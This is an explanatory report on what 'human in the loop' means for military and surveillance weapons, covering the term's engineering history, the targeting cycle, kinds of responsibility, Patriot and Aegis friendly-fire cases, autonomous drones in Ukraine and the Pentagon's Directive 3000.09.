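# "Human in the loop" in military and surveillance systems: what it means, who the human is and who is responsible

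## Where "human in the loop" comes from and the terms needed to judge it

A human is "in the loop" of an automated system when the system cannot take a given step until a person acts or approves. Engineers working on aircraft and spacecraft first used the phrase. Armed forces, police and governments now use it to answer worries about software that picks out targets or suspects. Whether this answer is adequate depends on which step and which person the speaker means, and on what that person could see and do.

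Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, gave a version of this answer during the war that the United States launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. In a video of 11 March, which DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) transcribed in part, he said that his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and that AI tools were helping them sift data. He said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," what not to shoot, and when. He added that the tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Five weeks later, at a Pentagon briefing covered by New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026), he said more loosely that "humans are always in the loop in this process."

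These are different claims. In March Cooper specified the last decision before a shot, but in April he specified no decision, so an analyst who merely cleaned up the data would satisfy the wording. He also did not identify the AI systems (according to DefenseScoop, the military had reportedly been using Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude) or explain which processes had shrunk to seconds. The missing explanation matters because the people who check the list of targets may have gained time if drafting the list got faster, but lost time if the checking itself was shortened.

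The pace of the campaign is a reason to ask whether people could properly check each target, though it doesn't prove that they couldn't. According to Cooper, cited in a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners may have chosen many of those targets long before the war, and many teams can work at once. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics argued that human checking might not keep up (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

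The Hindustan Times' *Admiral Cooper, the Warrior Diplomat Running Trump's War in Iran* reports that US military investigators thought it likely that American forces had caused the deadly attack on a girls' school in southern Iran in the first waves of strikes. Iranian authorities said dozens of children died. The profile does not connect AI with that strike. But if the investigators are right, a person presumably made the final decision there too, so Cooper's assurance would be as true of the school as of any missile site.

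### From feedback loops to guided weapons

A control loop compares a machine's actual state with its intended state and uses the difference (the error) to correct the machine. A thermostat does this with temperature. Early aircraft were unstable without a pilot making these corrections, so engineers wanted to describe the pilot in the same terms as the rest of the machinery. McRuer and Krendel (1957), in *Dynamic Response Of Human Operators*, set out to find a suitable mathematical description of him. Ten years later, the standard equation described the human operator using a gain (how strongly he responds to an error), a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, a further lag for nerves and muscles, and terms for how he adapts to different machines. It could help predict whether an aircraft would hold steady, but it did not address whether the pilot ought to be flying there.

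Reports from the 1960s show how the idea spread from spaceflight to weapons. *Manual-Control Simulation Study of a Nonlifting Vehicle* (Davidson, Cheatham and Kaylor, September 1960) described a NASA simulator for a craft like the Mercury space capsule. A computer solved the equations of motion, and a pilot "closed the loop between the computer and the cockpit" by reading the instruments and working the controls. The US Naval Research Laboratory's *Study Plan for an Investigation of Target Acquisition* (April 1967) proposed a similar simulation to test how well an operator could acquire targets for an air-to-surface missile.

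Two other documents from the 1960s matter more for judging the phrase today, because they give it such different meanings. In *A Method for the Analysis of Man-Machine Systems*, a report for Lockheed's spacecraft division, Cooper, Caines and colleagues (1963) argued that it was a mistake to speak of unmanned systems, because there must be "a man in the system loop" somewhere, even if he only presses the button that starts it. By that definition every machine has a human in the loop, so saying that a weapon has one conveys no information about it.

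The tenth volume of NASA's series *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* is titled *Man in the Loop*. In that series, Smith (1967) wrote that a pilot in command needs adequate information to exercise judgment and adequate means to interrupt or alter any automatic function. The pilot must also be actively monitoring a loop to take it over. Smith was writing about flying and was not concerned with blame, but his conditions are still a good first test of a supervisor's control over a weapon. He also admitted that the experiments of his day could not settle what the man's role should be.

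As computers improved, the person's work moved from steering to approving. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes a phase after about 1970 in which engineers used computers to aid and carry out the operator's decisions. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation that engineers still cite. At level one the person does the whole job. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six the computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At level ten the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

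"Man" seems to have given way to "human" gradually. The 1978 abstract uses "man-machine interaction" in one sentence and "human operator control" in the next. US Air Force planners were using "humans" by the time they applied the phrase to drones, in a document that the newsletter essay *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* dates to May 2009. They expected people to move more and more from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would watch the machine carry out some decisions.

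### In, on and out of the loop

Take a gun on the roof of a military base that tracks approaching drones.

- **In the loop:** the gun aims, and a soldier sees the drone on a screen, but nothing fires until the soldier presses a button.
- **On the loop:** the gun fires ten seconds after it has locked on, unless the soldier presses stop.
- **Out of the loop:** the soldier has switched the gun to automatic and gone to bed.

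If the soldier faints, a gun with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop still does.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning autonomous weapons, has the same three categories and a warning about the middle one. Where supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference, the organisation treats the weapon as out of the loop, whatever its makers call it. Its example of doubtful supervision is C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An army publication described a human operator who certifies each target. But Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, put the time for overriding the machine at half a second. (Smith thought that a pilot might need 15 to 30 seconds to adjust to a changed control problem. Steering is a different task from vetoing a shot,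 but half a second is very little for either.)

Whether a weapon has a human in the loop can also depend on which mode it is in. South Korea tested the SGR-1 sentry robot on its border with the North. As the army had set it up in 2010, the robot could not fire without a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Anyone investigating a shooting would need to know which mode was on.

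A harder problem is deciding how much the loop covers. If it covers one trigger pull, the gun with the sleeping soldier has nobody in its loop. If it covers the night's mission, the loop includes the officer who decided which sector of sky the gun would cover and until what hour. If it covers the whole campaign, the general who ordered air defence for every base is in the loop for every shot. It is easy to widen the loop in this way. Singer wrote of C-RAM that the human is part of the decision, "but mainly in the initial programming".

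The RUSI commentary makes a respectable argument for the wide loop: people should exercise judgment when they can do so deliberately, with full information and no time pressure, rather than in the seconds of an engagement at machine speed. For a gun that defends a base against rockets, this seems right even to cautious planners, because a soldier with half a second to decide adds little. But an officer who approves a sector at noon does not know that a medical helicopter will cross it at midnight. An advance decision covers only what the person making it could foresee, so the argument weakens as the weapon operates for longer and over a larger area.

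Researchers who study operators use the term differently. For them, "out of the loop" can describe a person who is sitting at the controls but has lost track of what the machine is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) treats this as a performance problem that intermediate levels of automation might reduce. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) had already argued that automation may increase the problems with human operators, because designers usually leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. A weapon can therefore formally have a human in the loop even when that person has lost track of what it is doing.

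### The targeting cycle and the people in it

The final decision comes late in a sequence that soldiers call the targeting cycle, or the kill chain. US forces often teach it as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In plainer terms:

| Step | What happens | What a person may have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or analysts detect a possible target | Whether it deserves a closer look |
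| Identify | Analysts work out what it is, locate it and follow it | Whether it is a lawful target, and who else is there |
| Approve | Someone with authority weighs the military gain against the expected harm to civilians | Whether to strike, and with what |
| Strike | A crew or a machine releases the weapon | Whether to fire, wait or abort |
| Assess | Analysts examine the result | Whether to strike again, and whether something went wrong |

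Cooper's March statement concerns approval and the strike, but the sifting of data that he praised belongs mostly to the first two steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system can automate each of these to a different degree, so a strike can have a fully manual trigger after a largely automatic search.

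David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that what matters most is whether AI merely supports the kill chain or has taken control of it. This distinction is fair and is the best defence of Cooper's position, because commanders have always relied on intelligence prepared by other people and machines. But support starts to become control when the person approving targets can choose only from the software's list and knows those targets only through the software's description. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) makes analysts responsible for knowing when to question a machine's recommendation.

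"The human" may be any of several people. An **operator** works the controls and may release the weapon. A **supervisor** watches a machine that acts on its own and can stop it. A **reviewer** accepts or rejects what decision-support software recommends, often without touching a weapon. A **commander** sets the objectives, the rules and the tolerable level of civilian harm, and authorises strikes or delegates that power. One person may hold two of these roles, and a strike may pass through all of them without anyone examining the whole case.

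Reviewers and supervisors are especially prone to **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. For example, the soldier might fire because the screen at the base labels a helicopter as a drone, even though the outline looks wrong. The soldier might also ignore the sound of an engine because the screen shows nothing. Trusting a machine that is usually right is a bias only if the person keeps trusting it despite evidence that it is wrong in this case.

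### Responsibility, and the record of what happened

In politics, being "out of the loop", or not knowing, has long served as an excuse. Wiktionary's *out of the loop* quotes the *New York Times* of September 1976, in which a former aide to President Nixon denied that he had solicited a campaign fund and explained, "I was out of the loop." According to Political Dictionary's *Out of the Loop*, the expression first became common during the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. Someone in the loop is not necessarily to blame, however, because "responsible" has at least five meanings, and they can apply to different people.

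Go back to the soldier who shot down the medical helicopter.

*Causal* responsibility belongs to anyone whose acts or omissions brought about the harm. That includes the soldier, and perhaps the engineers who built the classifier and the officer who opened that sector to fire. *Moral* responsibility belongs to those who deserve blame, which depends on what each of them knew and could control. *Criminal* responsibility requires a court to find that an individual committed a crime with a guilty state of mind, such as intent, which a person who made an honest mistake often lacks. *Command* responsibility applies to a superior who knew, or should have known, of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It requires an underlying crime, so the soldier's honest mistake may protect the officer as well. *State* responsibility is a country's duty to answer for its breaches of international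 law and repair the damage, and it can exist even if no court convicts anyone.

Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself could be held liable for the actions of a fully autonomous weapon, and found each option unsatisfactory. Having a human in the loop appears to solve this problem, because the act can then be attributed to a specific person. *Losing Humanity* (2012), an account of that work by the robotics site Robohub, said that human operators authorised all strikes by the armed robots of the day, which made the decisions "traceable".

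Traceability means that a record exists of what the software recommended, who approved it, when, and which images were on the screen. Accountability means that someone must explain the result and face consequences for it. Either can exist without the other, since a military can keep a perfect log but classify it, or dismiss an officer over a strike that nobody can reconstruct. A log is most useful when it shows what the person could have known, which an entry recording only that "operator 4" pressed "approve" at 02:13 does not.

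### What to ask, in order

1. Which decision does the person make? Have the official point to the step in the targeting cycle, and say whether approval covers one shot, one mission or a campaign.
2. What happens if the person does nothing? If the strike goes ahead, the human is on the loop at best.
3. What written rule requires the person's approval, and who can waive it? Human Rights Watch (2013) took the US directive of November 2012 to require a human "in-the-loop", though its actual standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment".
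4. Who are the people? Ask for posts and numbers, and include those who prepared the information as well as the one who pressed the button.
5. Could they have refused? Find out what they saw, how long they had, whether they had the authority to say no, and how often they used it.
6. Who answers for the result, in which of the five senses, and who outside the chain of command can read the record?

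## Find out which decision the human makes: remotely piloted, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

Every weapon has a moment after which nobody can change what it will hit. For a rifle, that moment is the trigger pull. An operator may be able to redirect a missile with a camera and a radio link until just before impact, while a soldier who lays a mine gives up control months before anyone steps on it. An official who says that a human makes the decision could mean a decision made long before that moment. Readers can test the claim by going through one engagement in order and noting who or what decides each step. The most important steps are selecting the target, releasing the weapon and calling off the attack.

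### A Reaper strike

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American remotely piloted aircraft, is the easiest of these weapons to defend as having a human in the loop. A typical strike with a laser-guided missile goes like this:

1. A crew near the runway gets the aircraft into the air and hands it over by satellite link to a second crew, who may be on another continent. An autopilot holds the course, and the pilot tells it where to go.
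2. A sensor operator, sitting next to the pilot, points the camera. Software can keep a moving car in the centre of the picture once the operator has picked the car.
3. Someone outside the cockpit clears the strike. This may be a commander or, if friendly troops are nearby, a controller who works with them.
4. The pilot pulls the trigger.
5. The sensor operator holds a laser on the target, and the missile steers towards the reflected light. If a child walks into the picture, the operator can drag the laser onto empty ground and the missile will follow, provided that enough of the flight remains.

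Different people select the target, release the missile and can call it off, so a human is in the loop at every step. The pilot often decides only whether to release a missile at someone others have selected and cleared as a target, and many more staff work on the strike than the two in the cockpit.

Even with the same aircraft and crew, the last chance to abort depends on the weapon. Reapers also carry bombs that steer by satellite navigation to fixed coordinates. Once the pilot drops one, the sensor operator can't use a laser to divert it, so it still goes to the coordinates if a bus pulls up beside the car. The last chance to abort is therefore at release, perhaps half a minute earlier than with the missile.

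### Missiles and munitions that finish the job alone

A fire-and-forget missile is designed to need no human control after launch, so that the person who fired it can take cover. A soldier with a Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, looks through an infrared sight, puts a box around a tank and fires. The missile's seeker compares each new image with the last one and steers towards the match. The soldier chooses the tank, and the seeker only tracks it. If the tank's crew surrender after launch, nobody can call the missile back.

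This weapon is semi-autonomous because it engages only a target that a person has selected. Few people object to it. The flight lasts seconds, and the soldier is looking at the tank when it begins.

The label gets harder to apply when a person selects a type of target rather than a particular one. The original version of Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, could use its own radar to search an area set by the pilot for anything shaped like an armoured vehicle. If the pilot could see a column of tanks there, it seems fair to say that the pilot selected them. If the pilot knew only that enemy armour might be somewhere in the area, the radar did most of the selecting. Rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a man in the loop, which kept the Royal Air Force from using the missile in this way, so the manufacturer added a laser seeker that let a person point out the target.

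Loitering munitions lengthen the time between the person's decision and the explosion from seconds to hours. They circle over an area until a target appears, then dive into it. Many send video to an operator who approves the attack and can call it off. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* says that armed forces usually operate them with human approval, but that some appear able to apply force without it. So when armed forces say their operators approve every strike, they may be describing a practice that the operators could abandon without any change to the weapon.

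The Israeli Harpy does not need a person to approve each attack. Its operators choose an area and the kinds of radar signal to look for, and it attacks a matching radar whenever one switches on. The case for it is that hardly anything except an air defence radar gives off such a signal, so choosing the signals in advance largely replaces having a person identify the target on a screen. That is a good argument that the Harpy is unlikely to mistake something else for a radar, but a family living next to the radar is still at risk, because nobody checks who is nearby at the moment of attack.

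For any weapon in this group, an investigator should ask how large the search area was, how long the weapon could stay in it, what it was set to look for, and whether it had a working link. A claim that "the operator selected the target" is weak if the weapon could spend six hours searching a whole valley for "vehicles" without a working link.

### Patriot and Aegis: what a veto is worth

Air defences raise the opposite difficulty, because the person is present throughout but has very little time. Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and Aegis is the Navy's system for directing a ship's missiles. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts both among systems that have for decades been able to select and engage targets, under defined conditions, without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.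 It also includes the Phalanx ship's gun and weapons like the Harpy.

In both systems, a radar detects an object, and software uses its speed, height and path to work out what it probably is and how dangerous it is. In a manual mode, the operator is in the loop and must order each engagement. In an automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, and the system fires at anything that meets criteria officers set beforehand. The operator may sit in the same chair and look at the same symbol in both modes.

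Suppose a missile travels at roughly 1.5 kilometres a second and the radar detects it 90 kilometres away, so it will land in about a minute. If the software needs 10 seconds to establish the track and the interceptor needs 20 to reach the missile, the operator has 30 seconds to challenge the object electronically, call headquarters and decide. That may be enough time to press a button, but it leaves little time to find out that the software is wrong.

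An operator needs evidence to judge whether the machine has identified a target correctly. A veto is most useful when the operator has evidence that the machine lacks, such as a flight plan or a voice on the radio. An operator who has only the symbol on the screen can refuse to fire only out of a general distrust of the screen, and doing so risks the lives of the people below if the symbol really is an incoming missile.

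### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The battery's crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

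The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several contributing factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

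So a human was in the loop, in the strict sense, and gave approval. The other evidence the crew had, the lack of a reply to their challenge, seemed to confirm the software's output.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units had put their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, possibly caused by interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending them to be prepared to fire. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

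On Scharre's account, this case shows a flaw in the usual definition. A human was formally in the loop, because the system could not launch until a person acted and a person did act, but nobody decided to shoot. Anyone told that "a human must authorise the launch" should therefore ask what the authorising action is, and whether the person taking it would know that it was about to launch a missile.

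*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws lessons from both incidents. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the Army's internal effort to keep Patriot operators vigilant after 2003. The think tank that published his work describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Hawley has quoted an Army general who described the operator's day as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Such a job is very poorly suited to someone who must notice the rare occasion when the machine is wrong.

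There is also a case for Patriot's automation. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that at least eight of the engagements had succeeded. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot deployments. With so many chances for a mistake, even a very low error rate would lead to deaths. The board still criticized the way Patriot was operated. The system was largely automatic and crews had learned to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

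### Is automation the culprit?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, put the Patriot cases into a longer history in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and then studied well-known failures. Drone Wars UK, the campaign group that worked with them on the report, lists five in its summary, also titled *Meaning-less human control* (2021): the two Patriot shootdowns, Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines PS752 in 2020. Decades of such systems, in Bode's words, have "incrementally diminished" meaningful human control in specific uses of force. Operators now supervise the weapon instead of working it, and they have fewer tasks, each of which is harder to do well.

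Their argument matters beyond air defence. If armed forces have accepted for forty years that a person with a few seconds and a single screen is "in control", they can cite that practice as the standard when asked how much control a new weapon needs.

The evidence does not fit the argument neatly, because in at least four of the five failures a person chose to fire. The crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board, believed that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it as climbing. Had they relied more on the system's data, they might have held fire. Bode and Watts also chose their cases because they were disasters, so the cases help explain how control fails but reveal little about how often. Still, the person who pressed the button in the Tornado case depended on a classification that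 he could not check, and the fact that a person fired does not resolve that problem.

A more recent loss also gives mixed evidence. Late on 21 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) summarises the Navy's investigation, which found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. By the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to use "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire.

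### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

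A Kuwaiti fighter, not a Patriot battery as in the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, probably shot down the three US F-15s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report in which a US official said the pilot had mistakenly launched three missiles at the three jets. A former US fighter pilot found this perplexing, since a pilot on such a mission should first challenge the other aircraft electronically and should not fire at one that shows no hostile intent. By September, the Congressional Research Service was counting all three as friendly-fire losses, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026).

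If these accounts are right, the war's closest parallel to the Patriot shootdowns involved a trained pilot firing from a cockpit. That is a reason to doubt that more human involvement would have prevented the earlier deaths. The official phrase "air defenses" is too vague to distinguish the two cases, because it covers both a pilot and a battery in automatic mode.

A Patriot did feature in another incident of the same war, an explosion on 9 March that tore through houses in Mahazza, a neighbourhood on the Bahraini island of Sitra. Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* reports that about 60 homes were damaged and 32 people injured. It argues from the layout of nearby bases that Americans, not Bahrainis, operated the battery at Riffa. Bahrain and Washington blamed an Iranian drone. The Jerusalem Post reports that Bahrain acknowledged for the first time that a Patriot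 missile was involved after Reuters examined the analysis and sent questions.

An interceptor that comes down among houses is a different failure from one that hits a friendly aircraft. A Patriot could have been involved whether or not an Iranian drone was there. Outsiders can't tell whether a person chose to fire without records of the battery's mode that night, the classification on the screen and the operator's inputs.

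### Drones that lose their link

An operator usually steers a small attack drone by video, and the enemy tries to jam the radio signal. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this dependence on a human operator the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Armed forces want software that can finish the attack when the drone loses the signal.

The established version works much like a Javelin missile. The operator finds a truck on the video and locks the software onto it, and the drone follows the truck's image for the last stretch even if the video link fails. The operator has selected the target but can't call off the attack once the link is lost.

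In a newer version, the operator no longer chooses the truck, and manufacturers do not always make clear which version their figures describe. Zavadska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* that a Ukrainian system for bringing down Russian attack drones automates 95 percent of the interception. Readers cannot tell from this percentage whether a human decides to fire, because the remaining 5 percent could be that decision or the task of carrying the interceptor to its launcher.

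On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, published by the Ukrainian news site Главком, gives more detail. In his account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked whatever their recognition software found in a set area. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones flown there afterwards showed several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

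Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy, who made the claim in public, supplied the technology and so was in a position to know something, but he also has drones to sell. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that a military unit carried out the test and that he did not oversee it. No recording of the attacks exists, so the conclusion that these drones killed those soldiers is inferred from what the later drones showed.

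The date of the test is also uncertain. The news is from June 2026, and Kokhanovskyy said the test took place two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. But in mid-2024 the Russians were advancing on Chasiv Yar, and Ukraine's large counteroffensive was in 2023. He may have meant a local counterattack or had the year wrong. Some later commentary omits the test date. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* gives only the day the report surfaced, so a reader could easily mistake the test for a new attack.

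Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine never used the technique widely because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a drone regiment that took no part in the test, told *New Scientist* that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop. This is compatible with Kokhanovskyy's account of a single test, because Polozhukhno was describing only his own unit's practice.

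**The drone in Zaporizhzhia.** The evidence for the Russian case is better. On 6 July 2026 a drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The *New York Times* published an investigation on 24 August. *NYT* (2026), a summary of it by the Russian exile news site Meduza, reports that Ukrainian specialists concluded the drone had flown without an operator. It belonged to a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The wreckage they examined, from this drone and others of the same Molniya type, had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antenna for an operator's signals. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, and the specialists found images of the terrain on it, along with code that showed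 which kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack.

Earlier reports had warned of drones without control antennas. BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026) published photographs of one, a Molniya, on 1 July. Two days later, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported that such drones might evade early warning from conventional detectors.

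The missing antenna suggests that nobody could have steered the drone or called it off. It does not show that software chose the target, since a drone could also fly blindly to coordinates, as many cruise missiles do. The computer shows that the drone had the means to recognise objects. Only the code could show directly how the target was chosen, and the public depends on specialists from a country at war with Russia to report what it contains. *Times* reporters saw and photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. It is reasonable to believe the Ukrainian account, though it would be better if someone independent had read the code.

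According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators had directed the drone to a specific petrol station, and its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, was to choose the point of impact. The drone failed to get around a building next to the station and blew up nearby. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

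On this account of the attack, a human selected the petrol station but not the tank. A human was therefore "in the loop" for the first decision and "out of the loop" for the second. A Russian spokesman could correctly say that a human selected the target, and a Ukrainian investigator could correctly say that no human did, because they would mean different targets. The spokesman's version would not be much of a defence, though, because a person decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, and that was the decision that put a student and two other people in danger.

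The table applies the same test to the other weapons. "Until when" is the last moment a person could change the outcome.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Who can abort | Until when | What no person decides at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper with laser-guided missile | Crew and commanders | Sensor operator, by moving the laser | Last seconds of flight | Only the fine steering |
| Reaper with satellite-guided bomb | Crew and commanders | Pilot, by not releasing | Release | Whether to go on if the scene changes |
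| Javelin-type missile | The soldier who fires | The same soldier | Launch | Whether to go on if the scene changes |
| Loitering munition with video link | Operator | Operator | Shortly before impact, if the link holds | Little, while the link holds |
| Harpy-type munition | Software, within an area and category that people set | Operator | Launch | Which radar to hit, when, and who is beside it |
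| Patriot or Aegis, manual | Software classifies, operator accepts | Operator | Launch; briefly afterwards for some interceptors | What the software calls the object |
| Patriot or Aegis, automatic | Software, by criteria that officers set | Operator, by intervening | Launch; briefly afterwards for some interceptors | Whether to fire, unless someone steps in |
| Drone that locks on before losing its link | Operator | Operator | Loss of the link | Whether to go on if the scene changes |
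| Ukrainian "Terminator" test, as its developer described it | Software, within an area that people set | Operator | Switch to autonomous mode | Whom or what to attack |
| Zaporizhzhia drone, as Ukrainian specialists described it | A person picks the site, software picks the object | Whoever launches it | Launch | Which object to hit, and whether to go on |

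## Read the rule behind the claim

Armed forces that make an operator approve every attack by a loitering munition can drop the practice without modifying the weapon, unless a rule prohibits this. So an official who promises a human in the loop should be able to name the document that contains the promise. It may be a law, a department's own policy or a contract with a supplier, or there may be no document. The difference matters most when someone wants to break the promise. Only a legislature can repeal a law, but a department can rewrite its own policy, and the parties to a contract can amend it in private. If the promise was only a public statement, a spokesperson can stop repeating it.

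President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise its rules on autonomous weapons, and critics feared that human oversight would suffer. In June 2026, a Defense Department official responded in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that policy included "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official cited Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that a human operator had always been in the loop. Few officials give a document's number, but this one did, so anyone can check the directive and see that it does not require a human to always be in the loop.

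### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The policy binds the department's own staff. A deputy secretary of defense signed it, and the department can replace it without asking Congress.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who watches and can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. By that test, a pilot who sent the original Brimstone missile to look for any armour in an area would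 not have selected its targets.

The line is less firm for homing missiles that lock on after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets. The same missile could therefore change category if a crew uses it carelessly.

Designers of both kinds must allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each part of this standard is looser than it sounds. A design that *allows* judgment does not ensure that anyone uses it, though a separate paragraph tells operators to act with appropriate care and obey the laws of war. The judgment can be one that a commander made the day before. The "use of force" may mean a whole mission rather than each shot. The directive does not define "appropriate".

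One reason the rule is vague is that a ship's gun that must hit an incoming missile needs different supervision from an air strike on a house. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the text was meant to adapt to new technology. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed an opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. For anyone outside the department, the complaint seems right, because the department decides what level is appropriate and a critic cannot point to the level it failed to reach.

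Other paragraphs set requirements that an investigator can check. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does, and must show the system's status. Clear controls should prevent failures like the accidental Patriot launch near Karbala in 2003. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input.

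### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief for the first approval and the acquisition chief for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that realistic tests are planned or complete, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

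Four groups of weapons can skip this review, though the judgment standard still applies to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again against objects;
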